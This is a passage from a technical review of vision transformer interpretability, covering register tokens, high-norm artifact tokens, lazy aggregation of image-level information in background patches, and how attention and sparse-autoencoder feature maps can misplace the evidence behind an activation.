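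The skip connection has no attention weight, so the study compared the lengths of the skip term and the patch term in the last layer. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the skip term dominated in the giant model.

They also compared the class token at each layer with its final version. In the three smaller models, the similarity stayed low until it jumped at the last layer. In the giant model, it rose more smoothly, and the class token was already close to its final version one layer before the end. The giant model's last layer therefore changed the class token only slightly, and that layer's attention map can at best show where those small changes came from.

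Length is a rough measure of influence, because a few huge dimensions can make a vector long without distinguishing one image from another. Lappe and Giese therefore repeated the CKA comparison with patch-only and skip-only outputs. The patch-only output again represented the full output poorly in the larger models, so the skip term's dominance was probably not just an effect of length.

Lappe and Giese suggest that the largest models have more capacity than the training task requires, so they can form the image vector before the last layer. Earlier work on large classifiers found that classes often become easy to separate before the last layer. Lappe and Giese's explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

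### What registers collected earlier

A register starts out the same for every image, so any difference in it between an image of a dog and an image of a boat must have come from the patches through attention in earlier layers. The class token can therefore depend heavily on the dog's patches through the register, even if it does not attend to them in the last layer.

Suppose a register takes 0.9 of its content from a dog patch and 0.1 from a grass patch. In the last layer, the class token gives a weight of 0.8 to the register, 0.05 to the dog and 0.15 to the grass:

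| Patch | Last-layer weight | Through the register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Grass | 0.15 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.23 |

In the last-layer map, the grass is three times as bright as the dog, although more than three quarters of the content came from the dog. If the register had taken 0.1 from the dog and 0.9 from the grass, the map would be the same, but the totals would be 0.13 for the dog and 0.87 for the grass.

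Lappe and Giese's results therefore show that a last-layer map can poorly reflect where the image vector came from. They do not show that the model ignored the bright regions or made no use of local detail. Finding out which regions mattered requires a method that also follows earlier layers, or a test that removes patches from the input. Attention rollout can trace a path through a register if its matrices include the register.

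The results also cover only the last layer of one model family, and the problem appeared mainly in the two largest sizes. Lappe and Giese found no such disconnect in the Small and Base models, and Base is widely used. Other families may not follow the same pattern, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found artifact tokens in some small models outside the DINOv2 family. Even in the giant model, results vary so much between images that a map may be reasonable for one picture and nearly useless for another.

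### Removing the class token from smaller models

In their experiments with replaced registers, Parodi and colleagues also set the class token to zero after every layer. They measured how well the final patch tokens still worked for segmentation and for matching patches between two views of the same image. The table gives the scores before and after.

| Model | Segmentation | Patch matching |
|---|---|---|
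| DINOv2 Small, no registers | 70.8 / 33.7 | 72.0 / 56.1 |
| DINOv2 Small, registers | 71.3 / 70.7 | 69.1 / 68.3 |
| DINOv3 Small, registers | 78.5 / 78.5 | 78.9 / 78.2 |

Without a normal class token, the patch tokens degraded badly in the model that had no registers but barely changed in the two models that had them. The Base models showed the same contrast. Parodi and colleagues concluded that registers keep patch features from depending on the class token.

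The fall from 70.8 to 33.7 may exaggerate how much the patches need the class token's content, because zeros can themselves disrupt a model, as they did with the registers. The result for the models with registers is more convincing, since even an unnatural replacement made almost no difference.

Parodi and Segado (2026) called registers "load-bearing" in *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, an earlier and less cautious account of the experiments. The replacement tests in the later paper support only the weaker claim that a register-like vector must be present, regardless of which image it comes from.

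This fits Lappe and Giese's results for the same sizes. If a register adds nearly the same vector for every image, it can receive a fifth of the attention without affecting how the model distinguishes images, and the patch-only output will still match the full one. In the giant model, the register-only output did distinguish images, so swapping registers between images might do significant harm there, but neither study tried this.

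### Whether to keep registers

Lappe and Giese recommend that future models have no registers and no class token in the hidden layers. Without these, a model might store image-wide information in the patches again, so they also suggest training the patch tokens directly to prevent this. Their example is the method in *SINDER*, which pulls artifact tokens towards their neighbours.

Lappe and Giese did not train a model of this kind, and they acknowledge that its effect on accuracy is unknown. Inserting the class token only at the last block lowered accuracy in Ghiasi and colleagues' experiment, but a model trained that way from the start might adapt. SimPool, which pools the patch tokens once after the last layer, is close to Lappe and Giese's proposal and did not lose accuracy. Ma and colleagues mention another related model, CaiT, which processes the class token in specialised layers with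 their own weights, though it was trained with labels.

One argument for keeping registers is that they improve the patch tokens with little extra computation, as Darcet and colleagues found. The information in the registers can also be useful. In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on frozen DINOv2 models with registers. Each classifier used the class token joined to either the average patch token, as is usual for DINOv2, or the average register. They trained the classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet and three harder datasets: photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, artistic and other renditions, and black-and-white sketches. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

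| Model | Joined to class token | ImageNet | Hard photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Patches | 84.2 | 54.6 | 65.0 | 53.6 |
| Base | Registers | 83.8 | 57.9 | 68.8 | 55.1 |
| Large | Patches | 86.7 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 61.9 |
| Large | Registers | 85.8 | 75.3 | 79.2 | 62.8 |
| Giant | Patches | 87.1 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 62.9 |
| Giant | Registers | 86.6 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 64.4 |

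Using registers lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.9 points on ImageNet but raised them by 1.0 to 3.7 points on the harder datasets. The table has no row for the class token alone, so part of the gain may come from leaving out the patches rather than from adding the registers. The gain for the Base model does not contradict Parodi and colleagues, because a new classifier can use information from the registers that the model itself does not need.

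A close link between the class token and the patches may also have a drawback. *DINOv3* reports that segmentation was best when patch tokens and class tokens had a low cosine similarity, and that it got worse as the similarity rose during training. Lappe and Giese measured a different property. An image vector can be the average of patches that each differ greatly from it, just as (1, 1) is the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Still, the *DINOv3* result suggests that a designer who wants a faithful attention map should not try to get one by making the patches resemble the class token.

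Developers have mostly kept both the class token and registers. The largest DINOv3 model, with 6.7 billion parameters, has a class token and four registers, the same number as DINOv2. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for plain vision transformers, also includes registers, and in November 2026 Ma and colleagues still called them the "gold-standard" remedy during training. Lappe and Giese's warning about last-layer maps therefore probably applies to at least some of the large models now in use, but each model needs to be tested separately.

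## Why image-level information settles in background patches, 2025 and 2026

Lappe and Giese would prefer future models without registers, but a vision transformer that learns from whole images has to keep image-wide information somewhere. Without registers, much of it ends up in the tokens for background areas such as sky, grass or bare wall. Researchers offered two explanations in 2025 and 2026. One describes the mechanism, in which a few neurons add very large values to those tokens. The other is that training with labels that describe only the whole image, and with attention that reaches across all of it, makes background tokens a convenient place to represent the object.

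### Register neurons

Jiang and colleagues looked for the step at which large norms first appear. Besides attention, each layer contains a small network with a wide middle layer of neurons. Apart from a constant, each neuron n adds a fixed output vector $d_n$ to the token of patch j, scaled by the neuron's activation $g_n(j)$ there:

$$x_j \;\to\; x_j + \sum_n g_n(j)\, d_n .$$

A neuron with an activation of 50 and an output vector of length 4 would add a vector of length 200, several times as long as a typical patch token in DINOv2.

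Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the largest patch norms jumped after the MLP in layer 6 of OpenCLIP Base and layer 17 of DINOv2 Large. The class token began to attend strongly to single patches soon afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in the OpenCLIP layer and fewer than 25 in the DINOv2 layer were consistently very active on the patch with the largest norm. These neurons' activation maps matched the positions of all the artifact tokens in an image, not just the one with the largest norm.

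Jiang and colleagues called these register neurons and found them automatically in three steps:

1. Mark every patch token whose norm exceeds a threshold, 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2.
2. For each neuron in the layers up to the one where artifacts emerge, average its activation over the marked patches and then over many images.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2.

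High activations on artifact tokens could be a side effect of the artifacts, so the researchers also changed the activations. They copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero on all other patches. The large norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch, and the researchers could arrange artifacts in the shape of a heart. The same change to random neurons had little effect, even when they received the high activations of the register neurons.

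The output vectors must therefore matter as well as the activations. In OpenCLIP, the register neurons' output vectors have large values in the same few dimensions, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling. Something similar in DINOv2 may explain why *SINDER* found that artifact tokens from different images point in nearly the same direction.

Register neurons are easy to mislabel from exemplars. Ranking images by maximum activation would probably put images with plain areas at the top, so a researcher might label the neuron "sky" or "blank wall". That label would describe where the neuron is active but miss its effect, which is to increase the token's norm. Comparing the neuron's activation map with a map of patch norms would make the mistake easier to spot.

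### Moving large norms out of the image

If artifacts can move to any patch, they can also move to a token outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, filled with zeros, to models trained without registers. They moved the register neurons' activations to this "test-time register" without changing the models' weights. The table compares three versions of DINOv2 Large. Attention overlap is the IoU between the class token's last-layer attention map and hand-drawn object outlines.

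| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Attention overlap (IoU) | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The test-time register improved object discovery nearly as much as trained registers did. In OpenCLIP, however, object discovery rose only from 30.8% to 30.9%, although attention overlap rose from 34.7 to 40.0.

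A probe on DINOv2's test-time register classified ImageNet images with 84.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on an artifact token. A probe on a central patch reached 73.3%, and one on the class token reached 85.6%. The register starts as zeros, so it must gain this information as the model processes the image.

OpenCLIP Base needs something to attend to, but at least for classification it doesn't need the image-specific content. When Jiang and colleagues set the model's register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Accuracy returned to 71.3% when they gave each attention head one extra key and one extra value, both averaged from a test-time register over 1,000 images. These added vectors were the same for every image, so they carried no image-specific information. Parodi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion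 by swapping trained registers between images.

Artifact tokens lose much of the local information about their patch, so Jiang and colleagues could also use them against typographic attacks on CLIP. They located the misleading writing with text-recognition software and moved artifacts onto it. This reduced the attacks' success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the writing (7.6%). A feature's activation on an artifact token is therefore poor evidence about the pixels in that patch.

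The experiments mostly cover two models. They examine neurons but not attention layers or position embeddings, which may also contribute to artifacts, and they do not explain why training produces register neurons.

### Averaging artifacts away

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, repaired existing models with a small amount of training. Their method relies on an image's artifacts not shifting with it when it shifts by a few patches. They gave ten versions of each image, most of them shifted or flipped, to a frozen copy of the model called the teacher. They then moved the patch vectors back to their original places and averaged them.

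Suppose one number in a patch's vector is normally 2 but becomes 42 when the patch is an artifact. If this happens in one of the ten versions, the average is (9 × 2 + 42) / 10 = 6. Averaging makes the artifact much weaker but doesn't remove it completely.

A second copy, the student, had 16 added registers and learned to produce the averaged vectors from a single image. Training needed no labels and updated only the registers, the position embeddings, the patch embedding and the last attention layer. Segmentation on ADE20k rose from 35.8 to 38.1 for CLIP Base and from 47.8 to 48.7 for DINOv2.

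Chen and colleagues also found that tokens that clash with their surroundings do not always have large norms. These tokens had higher norms than neighbouring patches in DINOv2 and one version of CLIP, but generally lower norms in OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. Jiang and colleagues did find large norms in OpenCLIP, so the result may depend on the layer or the type of vector. Chen and colleagues usually took CLIP's features from value vectors, and Darcet and colleagues had already found that OpenCLIP's value vectors looked normal although its queries and keys did not. Filtering out high-norm patches would miss the low-norm cases.

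### Patch scores and Point-in-Box

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, set norms aside and asked which patches resemble the whole image. Their patch score is the cosine similarity between a patch's final vector and the class token:

$$s_j = \frac{x_j \cdot x_{\text{cls}}}{\lVert x_j \rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{cls}} \rVert} .$$

Dividing by the norms prevents a patch from scoring highly just because its vector is long. A convolutional network has no class token, so the average over all positions takes its place.

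Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the object. Shi and colleagues used ImageNet validation images that each have one annotated object. The table compares vision transformers with ResNet, a standard convolutional network.

| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
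| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers removed the large norms but slightly lowered the Point-in-Box score. DINO's transformer, which had no abnormal norms, scored only 45.3. A background patch can therefore be the closest match to the class token without large norms.

The comparison with ResNet is less clear because positions with longer vectors have more influence on an average. If one object position has the vector (10, 0) and three background positions have (0, 1), the average is (2.5, 0.75). Its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the object and 0.29 with the background, largely because the object's vector is long. A class token is not automatically more similar to the patches with the longest vectors. The comparisons between transformers avoid this problem.

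Similarity between a patch and the class token does not show which way information moved, so a high patch score may not show where the class token "looks", as Shi and colleagues interpret it. DINO's class token attends to objects closely enough that its attention maps outline them, yet in more than half the images the patch most similar to it is outside the box. The class token may have drawn on the object while a background patch ended up with a similar vector for some other reason.

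### Evidence for lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues call their explanation lazy aggregation. The training loss depends on the class token and does not directly supervise individual patches. Most images contain many background patches, and attention can carry information about the object to any of them. The easiest way to lower the loss may be to spread that information over the background and collect it from there.

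The researchers ranked each image's patches by patch score, removed some from the input and reran a Base model trained with labels. Removing up to 70% of the patches from the top of the ranking did not reduce accuracy, and sometimes raised it by about a point. Removing 70% from the bottom reduced accuracy by up to 60 points.

The pixels in the high-scoring patches were evidently not needed for the classification, so the class information in their tokens probably came from elsewhere in the image. The probe does not show that the model relies on those tokens. If masking blanks a patch's pixels but keeps its token, the token can still receive information from the object. To test whether the model relies on the tokens, a researcher would have to remove or replace them inside the network.

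The pattern also appears early in training. Point-in-Box rose only from about 0.42 to 0.44 during training, while accuracy rose steadily. Large norms appeared in DINOv2 only after a third of training, which is another reason to treat the two problems separately.

In the first of two further experiments that varied the suspected causes, Shi and colleagues trained a Base model with 28-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones, which cut the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Larger patches also change the measurement, since a 224-pixel image has only 64 of them and each covers three times the area.

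In the second, they limited attention to small windows of the grid, so that information could not travel far in one layer. The results are for a Small model.

| Layers with windowed attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| Four | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

This is better evidence that long-range attention contributes to the problem, because the patch size stays the same and the score rises with the number of restricted layers. In both experiments, though, the models with higher Point-in-Box scores were worse classifiers. Some of the improvement may come from the models having less image-wide information that could end up in the wrong place.

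### Pooling only some of the patches

Shi and colleagues' remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model builds its image vector. For each channel (one number in the vector), the model averages only K of the N patches. It selects these patches by stability, because Shi and colleagues assume that vectors on an object vary more smoothly from channel to channel than vectors on the background.

To measure stability, the method applies a Fourier transform along the channels of each patch vector, weakens the high frequencies and transforms the result back. If $x_{ij}$ is channel j of patch i and $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is its smoothed value, the score is

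$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{\lvert \hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij} \rvert + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In this invented example with four patches and one channel, $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore:

| Patch | Value | Smoothed value | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 3 | 2.9 | 29 |
| Dog's back | 2 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Grass | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sky | 6 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

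With K = 2, the channel's value in the image vector is the average of the two dog patches, 2.5. The ordinary mean is 3.75, and the maximum is 6, from the sky. The next channel may use different patches. The method counts how many channels use each patch to show which parts of the image matter most.

The order of the channels normally has no meaning in a vision transformer, because shuffling them along with the weights gives an equivalent network. Smoothing across neighbouring channels can therefore work as a way to recognise an object only if training with this rule gives the order some meaning.

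Shi and colleagues trained OpenCLIP Base models with different pooling rules. Their baseline, attention pooling, combines the patches using learned weights. The segmentation test assigns each patch the class whose text vector it matches best, without further training.

| Pooling during training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC segmentation (mIoU) | COCO segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
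| Maximum | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| Most stable patch (K = 1) | 53.5 | 72.7 | 13.5 |
| 49 most stable | 55.8 | 75.8 | **18.5** |
| 98 most stable | **56.2** | **75.9** | 18.0 |
| All 196 | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

The pooling rule's effect on the patches is a more likely cause of the poor segmentation than the further learned matrices that attention pooling applies to them. Those matrices could make the patch vectors match text poorly even if the vectors describe the right regions. But segmentation was almost as bad when all 196 patches were used, which is the same as taking the plain mean and involves no such matrices.

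Most of the improvement on VOC does not depend on the stability score. Plain maximum pooling already reached 71.9, and choosing the single most stable patch added less than a point. Leaving some patches out of each channel seems to matter most. Otherwise, training pushes every patch towards the caption, including those in the background, instead of letting some represent something else. The stability score may still help in choosing more than one patch, which recovered the accuracy that maximum pooling lost.

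In the convolutional networks of 2016, by contrast, the mean gave slightly better localisation than the maximum. Each cell in those networks depended mainly on nearby pixels, so a background cell could not easily copy information from the object. In a transformer, a background patch can easily copy this information and so raise the average without describing its own part of the image.

A label-trained Base model with 49 patches gave similar but weaker results. Object localisation on VOC 2007 was 15.3% with the mean, 30.4% with the most stable patch and 32.1% with the seven most stable. Accuracy was between 64.3% and 64.8% for all three.

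The pooling rule used in training affects which patches carry a feature, so it can matter as much as the rule a researcher uses to rank images.

### What one patch per image can establish

Point-in-Box uses only the top-scoring patch, so it has the same weakness as the pointing game and the maximum rule. Suppose 60 patches on a dog each score 0.80, one patch of sky scores 0.81 and all other patches score 0.10. The image counts as a miss, although the scores outline the dog almost perfectly. If instead one dog patch scores 0.50, the other 59 score 0.20 and every background patch scores 0.45, the image counts as a hit, although nearly all the image-level information seems to be in the background.

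The measure also needs a baseline, because a patch chosen at random would land in the box about as often as the box's share of the image. If boxes covered 45% of the average image, random choice would score about 45, slightly above the label-trained transformer's 42.7. A score near that baseline would be compatible with no preference between object and background. A box also includes some background around the object, so a patch counted as a hit can still show background, such as grass.

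The full distribution of patch scores gives Shi and colleagues better evidence for a preference, since background patches dominate the high scores and object patches cluster lower. The pooling experiment also tests all the patches. For OpenAI's CLIP Base, LaSt-ViT raised VOC segmentation from 49.0 to 75.0, while Point-in-Box for CLIP rose only from 39.8 to 50.1. A change in the top patch is therefore a poor guide to how much the other patches have changed.

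### How the two accounts fit together

Register neurons explain how some tokens get very large norms, and lazy aggregation is a possible reason why image-level information enters the background. LaSt-ViT raised Point-in-Box and also removed the large norms, which suggests that in some models they may be a later effect of lazy aggregation.

Ma and colleagues traced such a sequence in DINOv2 Large, using 100 images and following the background patches that received more attention from the class token in the last layer than any object patch did. These patches began to attend unusually strongly to the class token around layer 13, and the attention weight peaked at 0.40 in layer 15. The patches' norms rose sharply around layer 17, where Jiang and colleagues had located the register neurons' effect. The class token attended strongly to these patches only from about layer 18.

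A simplified calculation shows how repeated reading from the class token could erase local content. Suppose every patch gives the class token an attention weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in each layer. Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest distance between a patch and the class token at layer $\ell$, divided by the class token's length. If the class token keeps the same direction and the layers contain only attention and residual connections, then

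$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, five layers reduce the distance to at most 0.8⁵ of its starting value, or about a third. In the real model, only some patches attend to the class token this strongly, and only in a few layers, so the calculation shows a tendency but does not predict which patches will change.

To test the cause directly, Ma and colleagues capped the attention that patches could give to the class token and spread the excess among the other tokens. They did not change the class token's own attention.

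| Cap | Norm, selected background patches | Norm, object patches | Class token's attention to the selected patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523.0 | 56.7 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354.3 | 55.3 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 288.8 | 54.5 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173.1 | 52.8 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124.1 | 51.3 | 0.115 |

Tighter caps produced smaller norms, so reading from the class token clearly contributes to them. But even without it, the selected patches had norms more than twice as large as those of ordinary patches, which points to at least one other cause. This route is also not universal, since patches in the label-trained model that Vilas and colleagues studied got their class information from one another instead.

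Misplaced information seems to be the bigger obstacle in OpenCLIP Large, and large norms in DINOv2 Large. OpenCLIP Large scored 33.4 on zero-shot segmentation of VOC 2012 without changes and 35.1 with a test-time register, which targets large norms. The score rose to 40.5 when Ma and colleagues stopped patches from attending to the class token, and to 45.1 when the model was fine-tuned to avoid extreme attention to that token. In DINOv2 Large, a test-time register raised object discovery on VOC 2007 from 60.1% to 64.6%, while blocking the class token raised it only to 61.7%.

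A researcher cannot tell from token norms alone whether a heatmap is trustworthy. Filtering out the tokens with the largest norms would remove DINOv2's obvious artifacts but leave background patches that have ordinary norms and contain information about the object's class.

### Semantic diffusion

In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su Linxiang argues against keeping image-level information out of patch tokens entirely. Some spreading is useful because the rest of the picture can show whether a white patch belongs to a sheep or a cloud. Su uses the term semantic diffusion for image-level information that spreads through the patches beyond what their own content justifies.

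Segmentation from shallow layers was poor, which showed that local information alone is not enough. Attaching the class token to every patch vector improved segmentation and largely removed the decline in the last layers. Image-level information therefore helps to label patches, but the patch tokens may not need to hold it. Since every patch received the same class token, a model could store image-level and local information separately and combine them only when a task needs both.

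Su instead made attention more selective by replacing the softmax with a function called entmax-1.5. For a list of scores z, the weights are

$$a_i = \left[\frac{z_i - \tau}{2}\right]_+^2 ,$$

where + sets negative values to zero before squaring and $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. With scores of 2 for a dog and 0 each for grass and sky, $\tau$ is 0 and the weights are exactly 1, 0 and 0. Softmax would give 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A token can still attend to any part of the image, but it no longer has to take a little from everywhere.

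The table compares this change to adding four registers and to using separate weights for class and patch tokens, as Marouani and colleagues do. All comparisons use small DINO models trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC segmentation | ADE20k segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.5 | 42.8 | 19.9 |
| Four registers | 70.0 | 44.3 | 19.5 |
| Separate weights | 70.0 | 46.2 | 20.5 |
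| Entmax-1.5 | 70.1 | 48.8 | 22.0 |

Selective attention improved segmentation by 6 points on VOC without the accuracy loss that windowed attention caused. On depth estimation it was only slightly better than the standard model. Su trained with only one random seed and tested only one model size, and it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to the large models, where artifact tokens cause the most trouble.

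## Where a feature fires and what makes it fire, 2025 and 2026

When background patches hold information about an object, a feature can fire (become active) in one part of an image because of something in another part. The activation map then correctly shows where the feature fires, but not where the evidence for it lies. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which describes a vision transformer for medical images, similarly states that a patch token in the last layer can influence a prediction without being at the position of the evidence behind it.

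In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured the gap between where a feature fires and what makes it fire. Some traced single activations back to the input image, while others altered the image and recorded how the activations changed.

### Tracing one activation back to the image

Han and colleagues developed Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) for features whose most active patches seem to have little in common. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of a large CLIP model with 14-pixel patches. For each feature and image, the method works as follows:

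1. Find the token on which the feature is most active.
2. Treat that one activation as the target and divide it among the input patches with an attribution method, preferably AttnLRP.
3. Compare the resulting attribution map with the activation map.

Han and colleagues labelled one feature "despair". It is most active on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution map for that activation highlights pills spilled elsewhere in the picture. A researcher who ranked images by maximum activation would find a suitable picture but look at the wrong part of it.

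A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the floor token gives 0.1 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to the pills and 0.3 to a face, and their value vectors score 0, 12 and 6 for the feature. The contributions are 0, 7.2 and 1.8, so the floor token's total of 9 comes entirely from the pills and the face.

Han and colleagues report that the "despair" feature fires only when the picture contains both a frowning face and spilled pills. The encoder's offset could cause this. Suppose the face and the pills together contribute 9, neither contributes more than 8 alone, and the offset subtracts 8. The activation is then 1 with both and 0 with either one alone, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0. The attribution map might look much the same without the offset, so it can't show whether the feature needs both. To find out, a researcher would have to cover the pills and the face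 separately.

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) give further examples from the same kind of model. The patches where one layer 22 feature was most active seemed arbitrary. Its attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so they labelled the feature "three". This label would be hard to guess from the activation maps, but it is based on few examples, and many pictures contain three of something. Measuring the feature on groups of two and four would be a stronger test.

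### Testing the attribution maps

Han and colleagues checked their maps with insertion tests that measured the feature's activation instead of a class probability. They added patches to a blank image in order of attribution, then repeated the test with the most active patches first. Attribution order restored the activation faster across the layers. It was also modestly better than activation order for features that fire on the same patches that cause them to fire. AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution from many partly covered images.

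For features like "despair", adding the most active patches first is an easy baseline to beat, because it starts with the floor, which shows nothing relevant. The tests are good evidence that activation is a poor guide to what makes such a feature fire, but they don't establish that the feature's label is right.

Kim and colleagues describe the method more cautiously than the 2025 paper did. They replace "Causal" in its name with "Concept-Anchored" and call the insertion test a proxy for whether the highlighted evidence is sufficient. The new wording fits the method better because attribution divides up an activation without changing the image, so only the insertion test is an intervention.

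Their maps also don't show whether a patch raises or lowers the activation. AttnLRP gives each patch a vector of positive and negative values, which Kim and colleagues reduce to its Euclidean length. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, so a patch that lowers the activation can look as bright as one that raises it.

### How many features fire away from their evidence

Han and colleagues reviewed the first 100 features in each layer by hand to estimate how common the problem is. They counted a feature as non-local if its most active patches did not match its attribution map. The share of non-local features peaked at about 14% in layer 22 of 24. Non-local features were rare before layer 9, and all of them were active only on the class token.

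The early cases don't show information moving between patches. A class-token feature has no position in the image, so it has no activation map that an attribution map could match. Attribution is still useful for such features because there is no activation map to consult. For one that Kim and colleagues labelled "green image", the attribution map was bright on green areas throughout the scene.

The 14% figure is a rough estimate. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 22%. The features may also be unusual, because the study used Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries. The first features in such a dictionary must work without the later ones and tend to be more general. The count also depends on AttnLRP identifying the evidence correctly and on judgements that Han and colleagues acknowledge were subjective. They studied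 only one CLIP model, so the share could differ in others.

### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found a more regular pattern in the Base DINOv2 model with four registers. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features, of which about eight are active on each token, and calculated how much each feature contributes to a linear classifier. If $\bar h_k$ is the average activation of feature k over tokens, $d_k$ its decoder direction and $e_c$ the classifier's vector for class c, the importance is

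$$I_{k,c} = \bar h_k\,(d_k \cdot e_c).$$

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was active across much of the background but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts.

The importance formula uses the mean, so it favours widespread features like these over features that are strong on only a few patches, such as an ear feature. This is appropriate because the classifier also averages the patches.

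To find what these features depend on, Fel and colleagues used RISE, which covers random parts of the image and measures the response. A patch's score is the average activation over all the masks m that leave it visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[h(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\right].$$

Suppose the activation is 6 whenever a rabbit's single patch is visible and 0 otherwise, and that each mask leaves each patch visible independently with probability one half. The rabbit patch then scores 6. Each grass patch has no effect on the activation but still gets a baseline score of 3, because the rabbit is visible in half the masks that leave that grass patch visible.

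In maps computed from 8,000 masked images each, the animal was consistently the most important region, even though the features fired around it. The features also disappeared when Fel and colleagues removed the animal. An activation map alone would suggest that the classifier relied on the background. The model has registers, so artifact tokens are unlikely to explain the activations around the animal.

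Fel and colleagues interpret an Elsewhere concept as a kind of learned negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not in this patch. The masking test is evidence that the concept depends on the object, but not necessarily that it represents negation. Attention might instead spread class information over the whole picture, as Shi and colleagues propose in their account of lazy aggregation. In patches on the animal, more specific features for ears or fur could then take most of the eight or so places for active features and leave the general feature at zero.

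Elsewhere features can also produce misleading exemplars. If a rabbit covers 20 patches in one image and 150 in another, an Elsewhere feature might be active on the remaining 236 and 106 patches. Ranking images by the number of active patches would put the small rabbit first, as would ranking by mean activation if the activations were equally strong. The top images would be mostly lawn, and a researcher might label the feature "grass".

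Gu and colleagues found a similar feature in DINOv3. When they traced a class-token feature back to patch features, an "elsewhere" feature had the highest attribution. Their benchmark for explanations excludes features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so it would leave out most features of this kind.

In that benchmark, a language model sees examples of a feature and predicts which of two similar images activates it more, so guessing would score 50%. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs, the model scored 66.3% with top images and heatmaps, and 73.0% when Gu and colleagues added images with low activation. Top images and heatmaps therefore left much uncertainty about what activates a feature, even for features that fire mostly on the object.

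### Shifting the image by one patch

Ro and colleagues looked for context-dependent features without using attribution. If a feature responds to what is in a patch, its activation should follow that content when the image shifts slightly. Their Contextual Dependency Score measures how far the activation map moves instead:

1. Take the five images that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Resize each image to one row and one column of patches more than the model accepts. Cut one crop from the top-left corner and another from the bottom-right.
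3. Compute the feature's activation map for both crops, and keep only the patches that appear in both.
4. Scale each map to add up to 1, and measure how far activation has to move to turn one map into the other.
5. Divide the distance by the diagonal of the shared grid, and average over the five images.

In a large CLIP model with a 16 by 16 grid, the two crops share 15 by 15 patches with identical pixels. The measure in step 4 is the earth mover's distance (EMD), which multiplies each amount moved by the distance it travels and finds the smallest possible total. If a quarter of the activation moves four patches and the rest stays in place, the distance is 0.25 × 4 = 1. For a grid of p by p patches, with $M_{i,1}$ and $M_{i,2}$ as the two maps for image i, the score is

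$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\operatorname{EMD}(M_{i,1},\, M_{i,2})}{(p-1)\sqrt{2}}.$$

Before scoring features, Ro and colleagues compared the class token's attention in the two crops, separately for artifact tokens and ordinary patch tokens. The table gives the average distance in patches over 1,000 images.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Artifact tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Base | 2.50 | 5.39 |
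| CLIP Large | 1.33 | 4.41 |
| CLIP Large, 336-pixel images | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| DINOv2 Base | 0.61 | 6.96 |
| DeiT-III Base | 0.38 | 5.97 |

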